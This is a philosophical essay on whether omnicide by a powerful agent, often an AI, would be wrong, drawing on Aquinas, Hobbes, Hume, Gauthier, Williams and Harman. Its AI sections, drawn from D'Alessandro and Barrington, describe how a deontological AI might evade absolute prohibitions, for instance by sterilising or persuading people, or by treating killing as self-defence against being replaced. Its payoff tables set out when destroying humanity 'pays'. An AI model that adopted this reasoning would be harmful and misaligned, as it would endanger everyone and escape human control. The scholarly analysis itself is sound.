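Some philosophers think that extinction would be a loss even if it gave no individual a complaint. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) distinguishes this loss from the wrong of killing. On the view he takes from Thomas Aquinas, killing the last human beings would be morally problematic simply because it would be killing. He offers three reasons why destroying ourselves would also be bad in another way.

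Riedener starts with Aquinas's idea that humanity has natural ends, which include having offspring. Individuals may stay childless, but the species as a whole would fail at this completely and irreversibly if it ended itself. He also sees such an end as an act of enormous pride, in which people overestimated their control over their technology and made a decision about life and death that was not theirs to make. He holds that humans are the most valuable part of the physical creation, so the universe would lose something that no number of lizards could replace.

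Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that, from an impersonal standpoint, it does not matter when humanity disappears. People want successors who will remember them and carry on their work, much as they want children, and this wish can be a central part of a good life. But the wish is personal and local, and it is outweighed when those successors would be likely to suffer badly.

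The two accounts differ most over everyone choosing not to have children. Riedener considers this a total moral failure of the species, while Lenman thinks it might be sad for those who wanted successors but not bad from an impersonal standpoint. Riedener says that his argument does not depend on God, since people without religious faith may also believe that humanity has a proper role and a special value. Still, someone who doubts that a species can have a role to fulfil will find Lenman more convincing.

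Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, notes that utilitarians face a difficulty because a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia, yet only the loss of the utopia seems terrible. Clifton then raises the possibility that extinction is bad because it ends rational activity. A Kantian might hope to use this explanation, but the Formula of Humanity mainly concerns how to treat rational beings who exist, and respect for them doesn't obviously include a duty to produce more.

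None of this weakens the case against omnicide. The wish for successors that Lenman discusses gives the victims one more thing to lose, and Riedener can condemn the agent for pride as well as murder. An agent that killed everyone a week before an unavoidable asteroid strike would have done so would deprive humanity of only a week, but it would still wrong eight billion people.

### When the stakes are high enough

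Many people who believe in constraints do not think they are absolute. If killing one innocent person were the only way to save a million, a strict Kantian would have to let the million die. Most philosophers find this hard to accept. Threshold deontologists hold that constraints apply until respecting them would do enough harm, and that beyond that point acts should be judged by their consequences.

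If the threshold is a million lives saved for each person killed, killing eight billion people would be permissible only if it saved more than eight quadrillion. Far fewer people than that are alive today, but that many could live in the future. Riedener describes a future in which ten billion people, each living for a hundred years, are alive on earth at any time for the next billion years. That comes to 100 quadrillion lives, or 12.5 million for every person alive today. If all those future lives would be unbearable, and only killing everyone now could prevent them, the threshold deontologist would have to side with Smart's world-exploder.

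The threshold deontologist has a better answer to an agent that would replace us with people who have good lives. Failing to create happy people is not a disaster for anyone, and most believers in constraints think we have little or no duty to create them. So the threshold could allow an agent to destroy us to prevent extreme suffering, but not just to create more happiness, and certainly not to obtain metal.

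Any particular threshold looks arbitrary, because it is hard to believe that 999,999 lives are too few to justify a killing and a million are enough. But an absolute constraint also binds humanity's defenders. Suppose they could stop a destroyer only by killing an innocent scientist whose knowledge the destroyer needs. Riedener notes that utilitarians would presumably tell us to kill the scientist, while Thomists would forbid it. An absolutist therefore has to accept that humanity might be destroyed because its defenders refused to kill one innocent person.

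### Beings above us

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, imagines that the resources needed to make a hundred humans happy could instead support a million "super-beneficiaries", each ten times happier, producing 100,000 times as much happiness in total. A constraint against killing forbids killing humans for the sake of super-beneficiaries, just as it does for utility monsters, since a being's greater capacity for pleasure gives it no right to our lives.

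Higher moral status is a greater threat, because it would affect the constraints themselves. Many people believe that we may kill a cow to save a person but may not kill a person to save any number of cows. Nozick discussed this position under the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", though he doubted that it did justice to animals. If the position is right, beings as far above us as we are above cows could presumably sacrifice us to save one another.

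Kantians can deny that any being has a higher moral status than persons. Kant thought that persons have a dignity beyond all price, and nothing can have greater worth than that. On Scanlon's view, we owe justification to anyone who can assess reasons. A cleverer being would still owe it to us because, unlike cows, we can ask why we are being killed and assess the answer.

This is the right kind of answer, but it needs to explain why full protection begins at a capacity that we happen to have. A superior species might value some ability that we cannot imagine and deny full protection to anyone who lacks it, including us. Our own criterion is also a problem for us, because infants cannot ask for reasons either and we certainly want to protect them.

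However, humans' lower status would not excuse every destroyer. Most people who rank humans above cows still think it wrong to kill cows for fun or for something freely available elsewhere. So a superior being would do wrong if it killed us out of hatred or for materials it could easily mine on another planet.

Barrington gives practical reasons against trying to protect ourselves by teaching a powerful AI that humans are more valuable than anything else. If the belief is false, a capable system may find evidence against it and give it up. If we make the belief too firm to give up, the system will draw further false conclusions from it. For example, it might decide that our value comes from our human DNA, and replace us with a larger number of creatures that have human DNA but no feelings. A duty not to kill avoids the problem, because the system can believe that super-beneficiaries would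 be more valuable and still refuse to kill us to make room for them.

### When duties not to harm seem to favour extinction

D’Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI faithful to deontology, the family of theories based on duties and constraints, could still be dangerous. His main target is a moderate version on which the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting. He derives an argument against having children from it:

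1. Procreation causes someone to exist who will have both pains and pleasures.
2. To cause pains is to harm, and to cause pleasures is to benefit.
3. Harmful acts are wrong unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms.
4. The expected benefits of procreation to the person created are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So procreation is wrong.

David Benatar reached a similar conclusion by arguing that most lives are very bad. This argument does not require lives to be nearly that bad. Most people would call a life with 100 units of pleasure and 40 of pain a good one, but its benefits are only two and a half times its harms. If "dramatically greater" means ten times, the parents acted wrongly.

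Benatar also makes a "misanthropic" argument, based on the suffering that a new person will probably inflict on others. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill's "paralysis argument" goes further, though they use it to challenge deontologists and do not endorse its conclusion. Driving to the shops slightly changes when other people conceive children, so different people are born and the driver helps cause all the harms in their lives, whereas staying at home only allows harms to happen. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, and benefits count for much less than harms, we should do as little as possible.

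D'Alessandro himself thinks the paralysis argument can be answered well. Charlotte Unruh holds that if an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reasons against causing harm are no stronger than those against allowing it. The argument against procreation also has a weak point in its third premise, which is most plausible when we harm one person to benefit another. When the harm and the benefit go to the same person, we often accept a smaller margin of benefit over harm, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient.

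An antinatalist can reply that the surgeon is preventing a greater harm. In Seana Shiffrin's example, a rich man drops gold bars from a plane for people on the ground, and one breaks a man's arm. The injured man is better off overall, yet he seems entitled to complain because he never agreed to risk injury for a benefit he did not need. Shiffrin thinks procreation is similar in this respect. D'Alessandro notes that contractualists and believers in rights could therefore reach the same conclusion by insisting on consent, which an unborn child cannot give.

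Even if antinatalists are right that having children is wrong, it doesn't follow that killing everyone is permissible. Deontologists usually hold each agent responsible for its own violations, and D'Alessandro agrees that an AI with this outlook would presumably not kill people to stop them from procreating. But he finds two ways around this obstacle.

An AI might kill people to prevent its own future wrongs. It may expect people to use it to settle other galaxies or create digital minds, and so to bring 10²³ or more beings into existence. Some philosophers think that we should commit a few violations now if that is the only way to avoid committing many more later. An AI that agreed might kill ten billion people, because it would avoid at least ten trillion wrongful creations for each person it killed. It might also see the killing as self-defence against people who would make it a tool of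 evil, an idea D'Alessandro adapts from Korsgaard's reading of Kant.

The other way assumes that anyone who takes a rule seriously will want others to follow it too. An AI might then try to end procreation by any means its own rules allowed. It might consider painless sterilisation permissible, or persuade a small group of leaders who could persuade or coerce everyone else. D'Alessandro thinks extinction after such a campaign would be a catastrophe even if people went along with it, much as a suicide chosen under severe pressure can be a tragedy.

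The argument about future acts does not work for the agent in the standard case, because nobody can force it to create anyone and it can avoid the future wrongs by refusing. Refusing may not be enough for a weaker system. D'Alessandro points out that people would probably replace an AI that refused, and that it might regard its successor's acts as its own. Even then, the AI would have to accept that it is permissible to kill living people to avoid committing a later wrong. Anyone who believes in side constraints for Nozick's reasons will reject that, because each victim still has only one life and gains nothing in return for losing it.

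The argument about other people's compliance is more troubling. A powerful agent could end humanity by persuasion without violating a simple ban on killing, lying or coercion. D'Alessandro adds that a contractualist AI completely certain of its principles might dismiss human objections as unreasonable. This would misuse Scanlon's theory, since people surely have good reason to object to their own extermination, but the word "reasonable" does not by itself prevent that misuse.

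D'Alessandro does not claim that deontologists are committed to any of this. People who find that their theory implies they should kill everyone usually take that as a reason to revise the theory, but he worries that a machine would not.

### Prohibitions without exceptions

One remedy is to forbid certain acts absolutely. Barrington begins the case for doing this with AI systems by arguing that if a system wants to kill millions of innocent people, it is far more likely to have gone wrong than to want what we would want. Suppose we had initially put the chance that we would want such a killing at one in a million, and the chance that the system would come to want it by mistake at one in a hundred. Once the system wants to kill them, a mistake is 10,000 times as likely as a killing we would want. A prohibition would therefore prevent many disasters for every good act it blocked.

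This argument supports a prohibition even if no moral rule is absolute. But it is meant for people designing an agent, and it does not show that the agent would do wrong if the agent's conclusion were correct.

Barrington admits that the prohibition has to cover every act we want to rule out. If we forbid an AI only to kill, it might sterilise people, arrange for others to kill them, or make them so miserable that they kill themselves. We could forbid these too, but an inventive enough agent would look for something we had missed. We could instead forbid anything that leads to human extinction, but then we would have to say whether the agent may hand out contraceptives or argue honestly for having fewer children, and whether it would break the rule by failing to stop an asteroid.

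D'Alessandro raises the further difficulty that it is unclear what an AI should do if it is faithful both to an underlying theory that requires it to promote childlessness and to an added rule that forbids this. It might obey the rule and still search for ways around it. Barrington is more optimistic and suggests a design in which one part of a system proposes acts and another vetoes those that carry too much risk of violating a duty. The vetoing part would still need an adequate description of what to veto.

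### Small risks of killing everyone

An absolute rule must also deal with uncertainty. Almost anything we do has some chance of killing someone, so a rule against every such risk would forbid almost everything. A rule against only those acts that are certain to kill would permit an act with a 99 per cent chance of destroying humanity. D'Alessandro notes that a simple cut-off for acceptable risk also fails, because it gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. Yet an agent forced to choose between killing a thousand people and killing everyone must at least choose the thousand.

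Barrington proposes that agents multiply the seriousness of a violation by its probability and then round the result. Suppose killing one person has a weight of 1 and we round to the nearest tenth. If a drive to the supermarket has one chance in ten million of killing someone, its expected weight rounds to zero, so the driver may consider whether the trip is worthwhile. An experiment with one chance in a million of killing eight billion people has an expected weight of 8,000, so it is forbidden if a safe alternative exists, however valuable the results. With these figures, a risk of killing everyone rounds to zero only below one in 160 billion.

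This is better than ignoring all improbable outcomes, which would treat a one-in-a-million risk to everyone the same as a one-in-a-million risk to one person. It also ranks the options when all of them are terrible. Even a risk that rounds to zero still counts against an act, so the agent may not take it without a reason. Riedener reaches a similar result from Aquinas, who held that someone who kills by accident may be guilty of homicide if they did not take due care. For Riedener, avoiding a reckless risk of extinction is a strict duty, and we cannot make up for neglecting it by giving more to charity.

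Rounding has an odd consequence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver with a hundred chambers at Amber, and exactly one chamber is loaded. If chamber 1 is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but many other people will die if he does not pull it. If another chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nothing will happen if he refrains. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, he would have to refrain, because pulling the trigger would certainly kill Amber. If he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason to scare her. But he does not know, and his risk of killing her is only one in a hundred, which rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger if enough other lives depend on it.

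Ronnie pulls the trigger even though he knows that he would refrain if he learned the truth, whatever it was. Barrington accepts this result on the grounds that an absolutist cares about more than the value of outcomes. The result is uncomfortable, but any rule that forbids certain killing and allows small risks for the sake of others probably leads to cases like this.

Repeated risks are a more practical concern. An experiment with one chance in a trillion of killing everyone has an expected weight of 0.008, which rounds to zero. If an agent runs it a billion times, the chance of killing everyone rises to about one in a thousand, with an expected toll of roughly eight million. Barrington proposes rounding more finely as the agent's past risks build up, so that the agent cannot divide a forbidden risk into permissible pieces. The same danger arises if a billion agents each run the experiment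 once. To prevent that, the rule would also have to count other agents' risks.

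## Morality as an agreement for mutual advantage

Contractarians hold that moral rules are the rules self-interested agents would agree to because each does better with them than without them. On this view, unlike in Scanlon's contractualism, whether an agent needs to agree to any rules can depend on how strong it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* quotes Jan Narveson's two reasons for accepting morality: other people can hurt us, and we can all gain by cooperating with them. An agent that nobody can hurt and that needs nothing from anybody has neither reason.

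Foot could still call such an agent a villain, but this is harder for contractarians. David Gauthier, who developed the most influential modern version of the theory, asked what use a theory of morals could be unless its duties were "truly endorsed in each individual's reason" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*). By that standard, an agent with no sufficient reason to spare humanity has no duty to spare it, and does nothing wrong by destroying it.

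### The ring of Gyges

The challenge is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*. Plato's brother Glaucon, who hopes that Socrates will refute him, argues that people value justice only because they are weak. In his account, the best thing is to do wrong with impunity, and the worst is to suffer wrong without being able to take revenge. Most people cannot do the first or avoid the second, so they agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. Glaucon concludes that anyone with the power to do wrong would be mad to join the agreement.

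Glaucon tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges the Lydian, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it inwards. He seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon says that a just man and an unjust man would behave the same way if each had such a ring.

Plato thinks we should do what is right even with the ring, as *Why be Moral?* (Case 2022) notes. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates argues that injustice sets a person against himself and leaves him too divided to accomplish anything. The agent in the standard case is consistent, so this argument does not apply to it, unless Plato is right that nobody so unjust could be consistent.

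The ring removes only one of Narveson's two reasons. The shepherd no longer fears other people, but he still needs subjects to be a king, so it would have been foolish for him to kill everyone in Lydia. An agent loses both reasons only if it neither fears people nor needs them.

### Hobbes on equality and irresistible power

Thomas Hobbes based his case for peace on the assumption that people are so alike in body and mind that no one is invulnerable or can expect to dominate the rest (*Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In his view, without a government each person may do whatever they sincerely judge necessary to stay alive, and many will attack first because they fear attack. Everyone can see that such a war is bad for them, so reason requires each person to seek peace with anyone else who is willing, and to obey a common authority that can enforce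 it.

This argument fails if one party is strong enough to win the war at no risk. In *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, Field (2014) explains that Hobbes's early works treat a person's power as effective only where it exceeds other people's. If two people race to grab an apple, the slower one's speed achieves nothing. The combined strength of eight billion people would likewise achieve nothing against an agent that could overcome all of it.

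Hobbes discussed irresistible power when he wrote about God. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, he answers a bishop who thought it would be unjust for God to punish people for acts they could not avoid: "Power irresistible justifies all actions, really and properly, in whomsoever it be found". In *Leviathan* he derives God's right to rule from the same source. He thought that only God had such power, so no human tyrant could use the argument. But the principle does not depend on God's goodness or wisdom, so it would apply equally to an irresistible agent that hated us.

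Hobbes's right of self-preservation gives an invulnerable agent no right to kill, because the agent can stay alive without killing anyone. But the agent may not need such a right, since Hobbes also says that where there is no law, no killing can be unjust.

A better objection appeals to what Hobbes calls the laws of nature, which forbid cruelty and tell us to seek peace. We may decline to act on them when that would be unsafe, an excuse that an invulnerable agent never has. Whether they bind it depends on why they bind anyone, and scholars disagree about this. Worsnip, in *Hobbes and normative egoism*, sets out the main readings:

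- Thomas Nagel thinks that what Hobbes calls moral obligation is based entirely on self-interest. On this reading, an agent that war cannot hurt has no obligation to keep the peace.
- S. A. Lloyd thinks that the laws serve the good of humanity, even when keeping them is bad for the person who keeps them. They would then condemn omnicide whoever committed it.
- Worsnip himself thinks that all our obligations come from agreements we make out of self-interest, but that once we have made them they can bind us against our interest.

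On Worsnip's reading, the agent's history matters. Hobbes counts people as consenting to an agreement if they accept its benefits, so a dictator who grew up under the protection of the law might still be bound by it after becoming unstoppable. A visitor from another planet who never accepted anything from us would owe us nothing. But even the dictator may not be bound, because for Hobbes, as Pomona College's *Hobbes on justice and rights* puts it, moral rules play their familiar role only where political power guarantees safety, and no government could keep anyone safe from this dictator.

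### Hume's weak creatures

David Hume argues in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that justice exists only because it is useful. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would need rules of property. In a famine or a shipwreck, when keeping the rules would mean death, we no longer expect people to keep them.

He then imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thinks that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. Hume also describes beings who can each survive and reproduce alone. He thinks they would be as incapable of justice as of conversation, since none of them would gain anything by showing restraint. An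 agent that can overpower everyone and needs nobody combines the two cases, with humanity in the place of the weak creatures.

Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage about the weak creatures controversial, and Hume's own applications of it help explain why. Hume says that animals are plainly in the creatures' position. He adds that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to imagine that Native Americans were too, and so to throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The strong can evidently exaggerate how weak other people are, and may abandon gentleness along with justice. Hume also says that men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery, but that women can usually break up the men's alliance against them. Native Americans and women had more to offer, and more power to resist, than their oppressors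 supposed, but that would not help people who really were as weak as the imaginary creatures.

### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tries to show that purely self-interested people would have reason to be moral. Suppose two neighbours promise to help with each other's harvests. If both keep the promise, each gets 10. If only one keeps it, that neighbour gets 0 and the other gets 12. If neither keeps it, each gets 4. Each neighbour does better by not helping, whatever the other does, so two people who simply maximise their own payoffs end up with 4 each.

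Gauthier recommends constrained maximisation, which means keeping agreements with people who are also disposed to keep them, even when cheating would benefit you more on a particular occasion. If people can tell who has this disposition, those who have it will find partners and get 10, while known cheats get 4. Many philosophers doubt that it is rational to keep the promise once the other neighbour has finished helping. Michael Moehler objects that Gauthier has built morality into his account of rationality.

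Even if Gauthier is right about the neighbours, his argument does not extend to a destroyer. The cheat gets 12 only because the neighbour trusted him enough to help. An agent that can take what it wants by force does not need anyone's trust, so it gains nothing by being trustworthy.

On Gauthier's theory, people have a reason to include someone in the agreement only if that person can contribute something or at least threaten to disrupt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum find this unacceptable because it seems to leave severely disabled people and animals outside justice. If an agent could do everything we do with fewer resources, and had nothing to fear from us, all of humanity would be outside justice too.

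Gauthier requires bargaining to start from what each party has gained without making anyone else worse off, so nobody can improve their bargaining position by plunder. Suppose the agent and humanity would each get 4 by keeping to themselves and 10 by cooperating. Both would then gain 6 from an agreement, and the agent could not demand compensation for giving up the 12 it would get by killing us. Gauthier argues that self-interested agents would accept this starting point because people will not reliably keep an agreement that began with coercion. This reason does not apply to an agent set on destroying humanity, because it does not need its victims to keep any agreement.

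In 2013 Gauthier revised the theory to say that rational agents cooperate to reach outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Cooperation, with 10 for each side, is such an outcome. But so is destruction, with 12 for the agent and 0 for us, because switching to cooperation would leave the agent 2 worse off. Gauthier would choose between such outcomes by comparing what share of its possible gain from cooperation each party receives. This works only if the agent has something to gain by cooperating.

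Destroyers could also make an agreement among themselves that excludes us. Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people have historically had an agreement of this kind to dominate everyone else. A contractarian can reply that the agreement Mills describes is irrational, because it excludes people whose cooperation would benefit both sides. That reply would not apply to a trillion destroyers who had nothing to gain from us.

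### When destruction pays

Suppose cooperation with humanity is worth 10 to a strong agent. Destroying humanity is worth 12, because the agent would lose our help but gain our land and metal. A failed attempt is worth −100. If *p* is the chance of failure, the expected value of trying is 12(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 12 − 112*p*. This is more than 10 only if *p* is below 2/112, or about 1.8 per cent. An agent with a 98 per cent chance of success should therefore cooperate.

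Now suppose the agent hates us and values destruction itself at 50, in addition to the 12. The expected value becomes 62 − 162*p*, which is more than 10 if *p* is below 52/162, or about 32 per cent.

The limit also depends on how much the agent needs us and how badly failure would hurt it:

| Agent | Cooperation | Success | Failure | Destruction pays if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
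| Wants our resources | 10 | 12 | −100 | 1.8% |
| Wants our resources and hardly needs our help | 1 | 12 | −100 | 9.8% |
| Wants our resources and loses nothing by failing | 10 | 12 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Hates us as well | 10 | 62 | −100 | 32% |
| Hates us and loses nothing by failing | 10 | 62 | 0 | 84% |

Either power or motive can remove an agent's reason for restraint. An agent that bears us no ill will gains only 2 by killing us, but that is reason enough if it cannot fail. If it has a one-in-five chance of failing, its expected payoff from trying is −10.4, so it should refrain. An agent that hates us should go ahead even with the same chance of failing, because its expected payoff is 29.6.

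Power alone does not make destruction worthwhile. If success were worth 8 instead of 12, even an agent certain to succeed would do better by cooperating. But a stronger agent is likely to need less help, so strength also tends to reduce what it gains from cooperating.

Gauthier and John Rawls would both object to counting the 50. They regard spite, envy and vengefulness as irrational because these feelings make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible. But this agent knows it is giving up the benefits of cooperation, and it gets something it values more.

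### Why a strong agent might hold back

Real agents can rarely be sure they are immune, and this matters more the more they have to lose. If an agent could otherwise expect to live for a million years, its loss from failure might be 10,000 instead of 100. The limit would then fall from 1.8 per cent to 0.02 per cent for the agent that wants our resources, and from 32 per cent to about 0.5 per cent for the hater. Gregory Kavka read Hobbes as recommending extreme caution about risks, which would lower the limits further.

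Uncertainty can also be a reason to attack. Hobbes's people strike first because they cannot be sure of their safety, and an agent might fear what humans will invent later. Suppose that if the agent spares us, there is a 5 per cent chance that we will eventually inflict a loss of 100 on it, and that otherwise it gains the usual 10. The expected value of cooperation falls to 4.5, and the limit for the agent that wants our resources rises from 1.8 to 6.7 per cent. In any case, the argument from uncertainty does not apply to the standard case, where the agent is immune and knows it.

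An agent able to destroy humanity might one day face a stronger agent, and might then want a rule that protects the weak. Lawrence Becker defends a similar idea about disability, arguing that healthy people have reason to support a scheme that would look after them if they needed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who expect to stay healthy will not want to contribute as much as everyone else. An agent that expects to remain the strongest would likewise not want to give up as much for a rule that protects the weak.

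Sparing us would protect the agent only if a stronger newcomer knew about it and had some reason to reward it. The newcomer might have such a reason if it expected to meet something stronger still. But if one agent in the series knows that it will never meet a superior, it has no such reason to spare the agent before it. Its predecessor, foreseeing this, gains nothing by sparing the agent before that, and so on back to us. The practice of sparing weaker agents could survive if no agent ever knew that it would never meet a superior. The standard case rules this out too, since in that case nobody will ever be able to punish the agent.

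An agent that wants partners benefits from a reputation for restraint. But if it destroyed humanity, no human would be left to remember what it did, so its reputation would have to matter to someone else. Other powerful beings might see the destruction as a warning about how the agent would treat them, or they might not mind. In the *Republic*, Socrates points out that even a gang of thieves must be just to one another to accomplish anything. He means this as a point in favour of justice, but thieves who divide the loot fairly among themselves can still rob everyone else.

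Humans may also have something to trade. Even if an agent is better than we are at everything, it can gain by leaving some work to us, as a surgeon who types quickly can still gain by employing a typist. But the law forbids the surgeon to kill the typist and take her property, while an agent powerful enough to destroy us could take our land. If we used that land to produce goods worth 3 to the agent, and the agent could produce goods worth 5 on it, the agent would do better to take it. Trade gives the agent a stronger reason to keep us alive if it wants something that only living people can provide, such as our company or what we will create.

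Even if we had nothing to trade, someone else might bargain for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she recognises that his dog, Rosko, has moral standing. If she agrees, she has a duty to Rosko, who could not have bargained for himself. A few destroyers who were fond of humans could protect us in the same way if the others needed their cooperation. Our protection would depend on those few continuing to like us and the others continuing to need them.

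These arguments about reputation, trade and other people's affections do not require the agent to be vulnerable. An agent in the standard case might lose a useful reputation or a good trading partner by killing us, but by assumption it would still prefer to do it. If a good reputation raised the value of cooperation from 10 to 15, the agent that wants our resources would spare us even if it could not fail, but the hater would still prefer to destroy us, which is worth 62 to it. The hater has some reason to refrain, but not enough to meet Gauthier's standard for a duty.

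Hume's laws of humanity, by contrast, do not depend on what the weak can offer or threaten. They condemn an agent that kills us out of hatred or for metal, however powerful it is. Hume's *Sources of Morals*, a modern-English version of the *Enquiry*, bases this part of morality on a feeling for the happiness of mankind. Someone completely indifferent to that happiness would not care whether an act promoted or destroyed it. So these laws condemn the killing under every assumption of the standard case, but they motivate only an agent that has the feeling.

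An agent that wants to end suffering may be very compassionate. R. N. Smart's world-exploder could tell the creatures Hume imagines, who are too weak to resist, that a sudden, painless death is the gentlest treatment he can offer. They could answer that he is wrong about what is good for them. But if Hume is right that they have no claims of justice, they could not also object that the decision is theirs to make.

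## Whether an agent who does not care has a reason to refrain

Hume thought we condemn cruelty because we have a feeling for other people's happiness, but he did not think that someone without this feeling must be making a mistake. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he says it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to accept his own total ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort.

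Hume uses "reason" to mean the ability to discover what is true and false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but he thinks a desire represents nothing, so reason cannot show it to be false. We may loosely call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, or if we pursue it by means that will not work. The agent in the standard case makes neither mistake, so Hume could call its wish to destroy humanity monstrous but not irrational.

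Whether the agent has a reason to refrain is a slightly different question from whether it can rationally go ahead, because people often have a reason to do one thing and rationally do another. Bernard Williams answered the question about reasons with a theory that develops Hume's ideas.

### Internal and external reasons

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Williams distinguishes two ways of understanding the claim that someone has a reason to act. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if the act connects with something that already motivates the person. On the external reading, it can be true whatever motivates them. Williams argues that the claim can be true only on the internal reading.

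Internal reasons need not be selfish, because an agent's motives include loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as appetites. Reasons also depend on the facts. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink what is in his glass if it is petrol, even if he thinks he does. And a person can discover new reasons by deliberating, which includes weighing one aim against another and vividly imagining an outcome.

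Williams also distinguishes having a reason to do something from having most reason to do it. If the destroyer enjoys human music but wants humanity dead much more, it has a reason to spare the musicians but a stronger reason to kill them. An agent has no internal reason at all to let us live only if it values nothing that depends on us.

To argue against external reasons, Williams uses Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. The argument runs roughly as follows:

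1. If something is a reason for a person to act, the person could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain the act.
2. Nothing can explain an intentional act unless it motivates the agent.
3. An external reason is supposed to hold whatever motivates the agent, so it could explain an act only if the agent came to believe in it and so gained a new motive.
4. The agent must be able to gain that belief and motive by deliberating correctly.
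5. Correct deliberation starts from motives the agent already has.
6. If deliberation could lead from those motives to the new one, the reason was internal all along.
7. If it could not, the agent has no correct way to reach the new motive.
8. So there are no external reasons.

Line 4 is there because a person can acquire a motive without recognizing a reason he already had. Owen's family might win him over with a stirring speech, but this would not show that he had overlooked a reason before they spoke.

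Line 5 is the most disputable. Perhaps someone can come to see that other people's deaths matter in the way we can come to believe a truth of arithmetic, without first wanting anything that leads them to it. Williams considers the related suggestion that a rational agent is always disposed to do what it believes it has reason to do, so the belief itself would move it. He replies that this only postpones the problem, because we still need to know what the agent would believe. If it would believe "that correct deliberation would motivate me", we still have to explain how it could. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts that explanation of what a reason is, but it is less effective against those who think that nobody can explain the idea of a reason in other terms.

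On Williams's view, a real person who says he doesn't care may still have a reason to refrain. Williams admits that no clear line separates rational deliberation from inspiration or conversion. When a man refuses medicine and says he doesn't care about his health, we may still tell him that he has a reason to take it, because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. Likewise, someone who talks of killing everyone may love a sister whom he has left out of his thinking. Williams does accept that a person who would remain uninterested after full deliberation has no reason to pursue even what he needs. The standard case stipulates that the agent is such a person, but Williams stresses that this is a strong assumption and that we seldom know it to be true.

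Williams allows that we may sensibly call an agent who does not care cruel or selfish, or say that things would be much better if it had other motives. He objects only to calling it irrational, which he considers "bluff". By contrast, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) notes that for Kant, knowing that an act is right is enough to give an agent a reason to do it.

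### Harman's visitors from space

Gilbert Harman thinks an agent's lack of reasons also limits what we can truthfully say about its conduct. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he imagines intelligent beings from outer space who do not care about human life or happiness. The fact that an act would hurt us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman finds it odd to say that they ought not to attack us, or that it would be wrong of them to do so. We would resist them and regard them as terrible enemies, whom we might even have to destroy.

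He calls judgements about what someone ought to do, or what it would be wrong of them to do, "inner judgements". When we make one, he says, we imply that the person has reasons to comply and that we endorse those reasons. Other judgements do not imply this. We can still call someone evil, and we can say that mass killing ought not to happen, because that evaluates a state of affairs and does not tell anyone what to do.

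Harman thinks it sounds "too weak" to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, although what Hitler did was certainly wrong. Suppose, as an admirer might, that Stalin dreaded killing millions but went ahead in anguish because he thought the alternative was worse. We can easily say that this Stalin ought not to have done it, because the considerations against it mattered to him, so the size of the crime can't be what makes the judgement about Hitler sound odd. R. N. Smart's world-exploder, who kills to end suffering, resembles this imagined Stalin. But we can't make such "inner judgements" about an agent that kills us for metal. So the more callous a destroyer is, the less we can say about what it ought to do, though we can condemn it in harsher terms.

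Harman therefore gives up part of the moral verdict on this agent, as well as morality's authority over it. He still thinks the destruction of humanity would be terrible and the act wrong. But if prohibiting an act means saying that the agent must not do it, on his view nobody can prohibit this agent from killing us.

On Harman's explanation, inner judgements are relative to motives that speaker, audience and agent share, much as "large" is relative to a comparison class. A dog may be large for a chihuahua but not for a dog. He suggests that the relevant motives are intentions to keep an implicit agreement. But he openly assumes, without argument, that being rational is not enough to give an agent moral motives. Anyone who agrees with Kant that it is enough can reject the argument at the start.

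In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Harman rejects the objection that if one agent is subject to a moral demand and another is not, some principle must explain the difference, and that principle would seem to be a deeper moral demand on both. One natural reply is that the explanation need not itself be a moral demand. For example, the rules of a chess club apply only to people who have joined, and this fact explains whom the rules bind without being another rule of the club.

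### The Martians in the classroom

Harman later turned the example into a test of whether people are relativists. He asks his students to suppose that Martians land on Earth, that our weapons cannot hurt them, that they do not care about us, and that they have no reason to refrain from harming us. He then asks whether it would be wrong of them to harm us.

Some students say that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm people, and Harman takes this as a strong sign that they are relativists. Others say that it would be wrong and that the Martians have a moral reason to refrain. When Harman reminds them that he has ruled out such a reason, some back down and conclude that it would not be wrong after all. He is inclined to think that only a relativist would back down. The rest reply that they thought he was ruling out only reasons of self-interest, and that they don't see how the Martians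 could lack a moral reason. Harman concludes that these students are probably not relativists.

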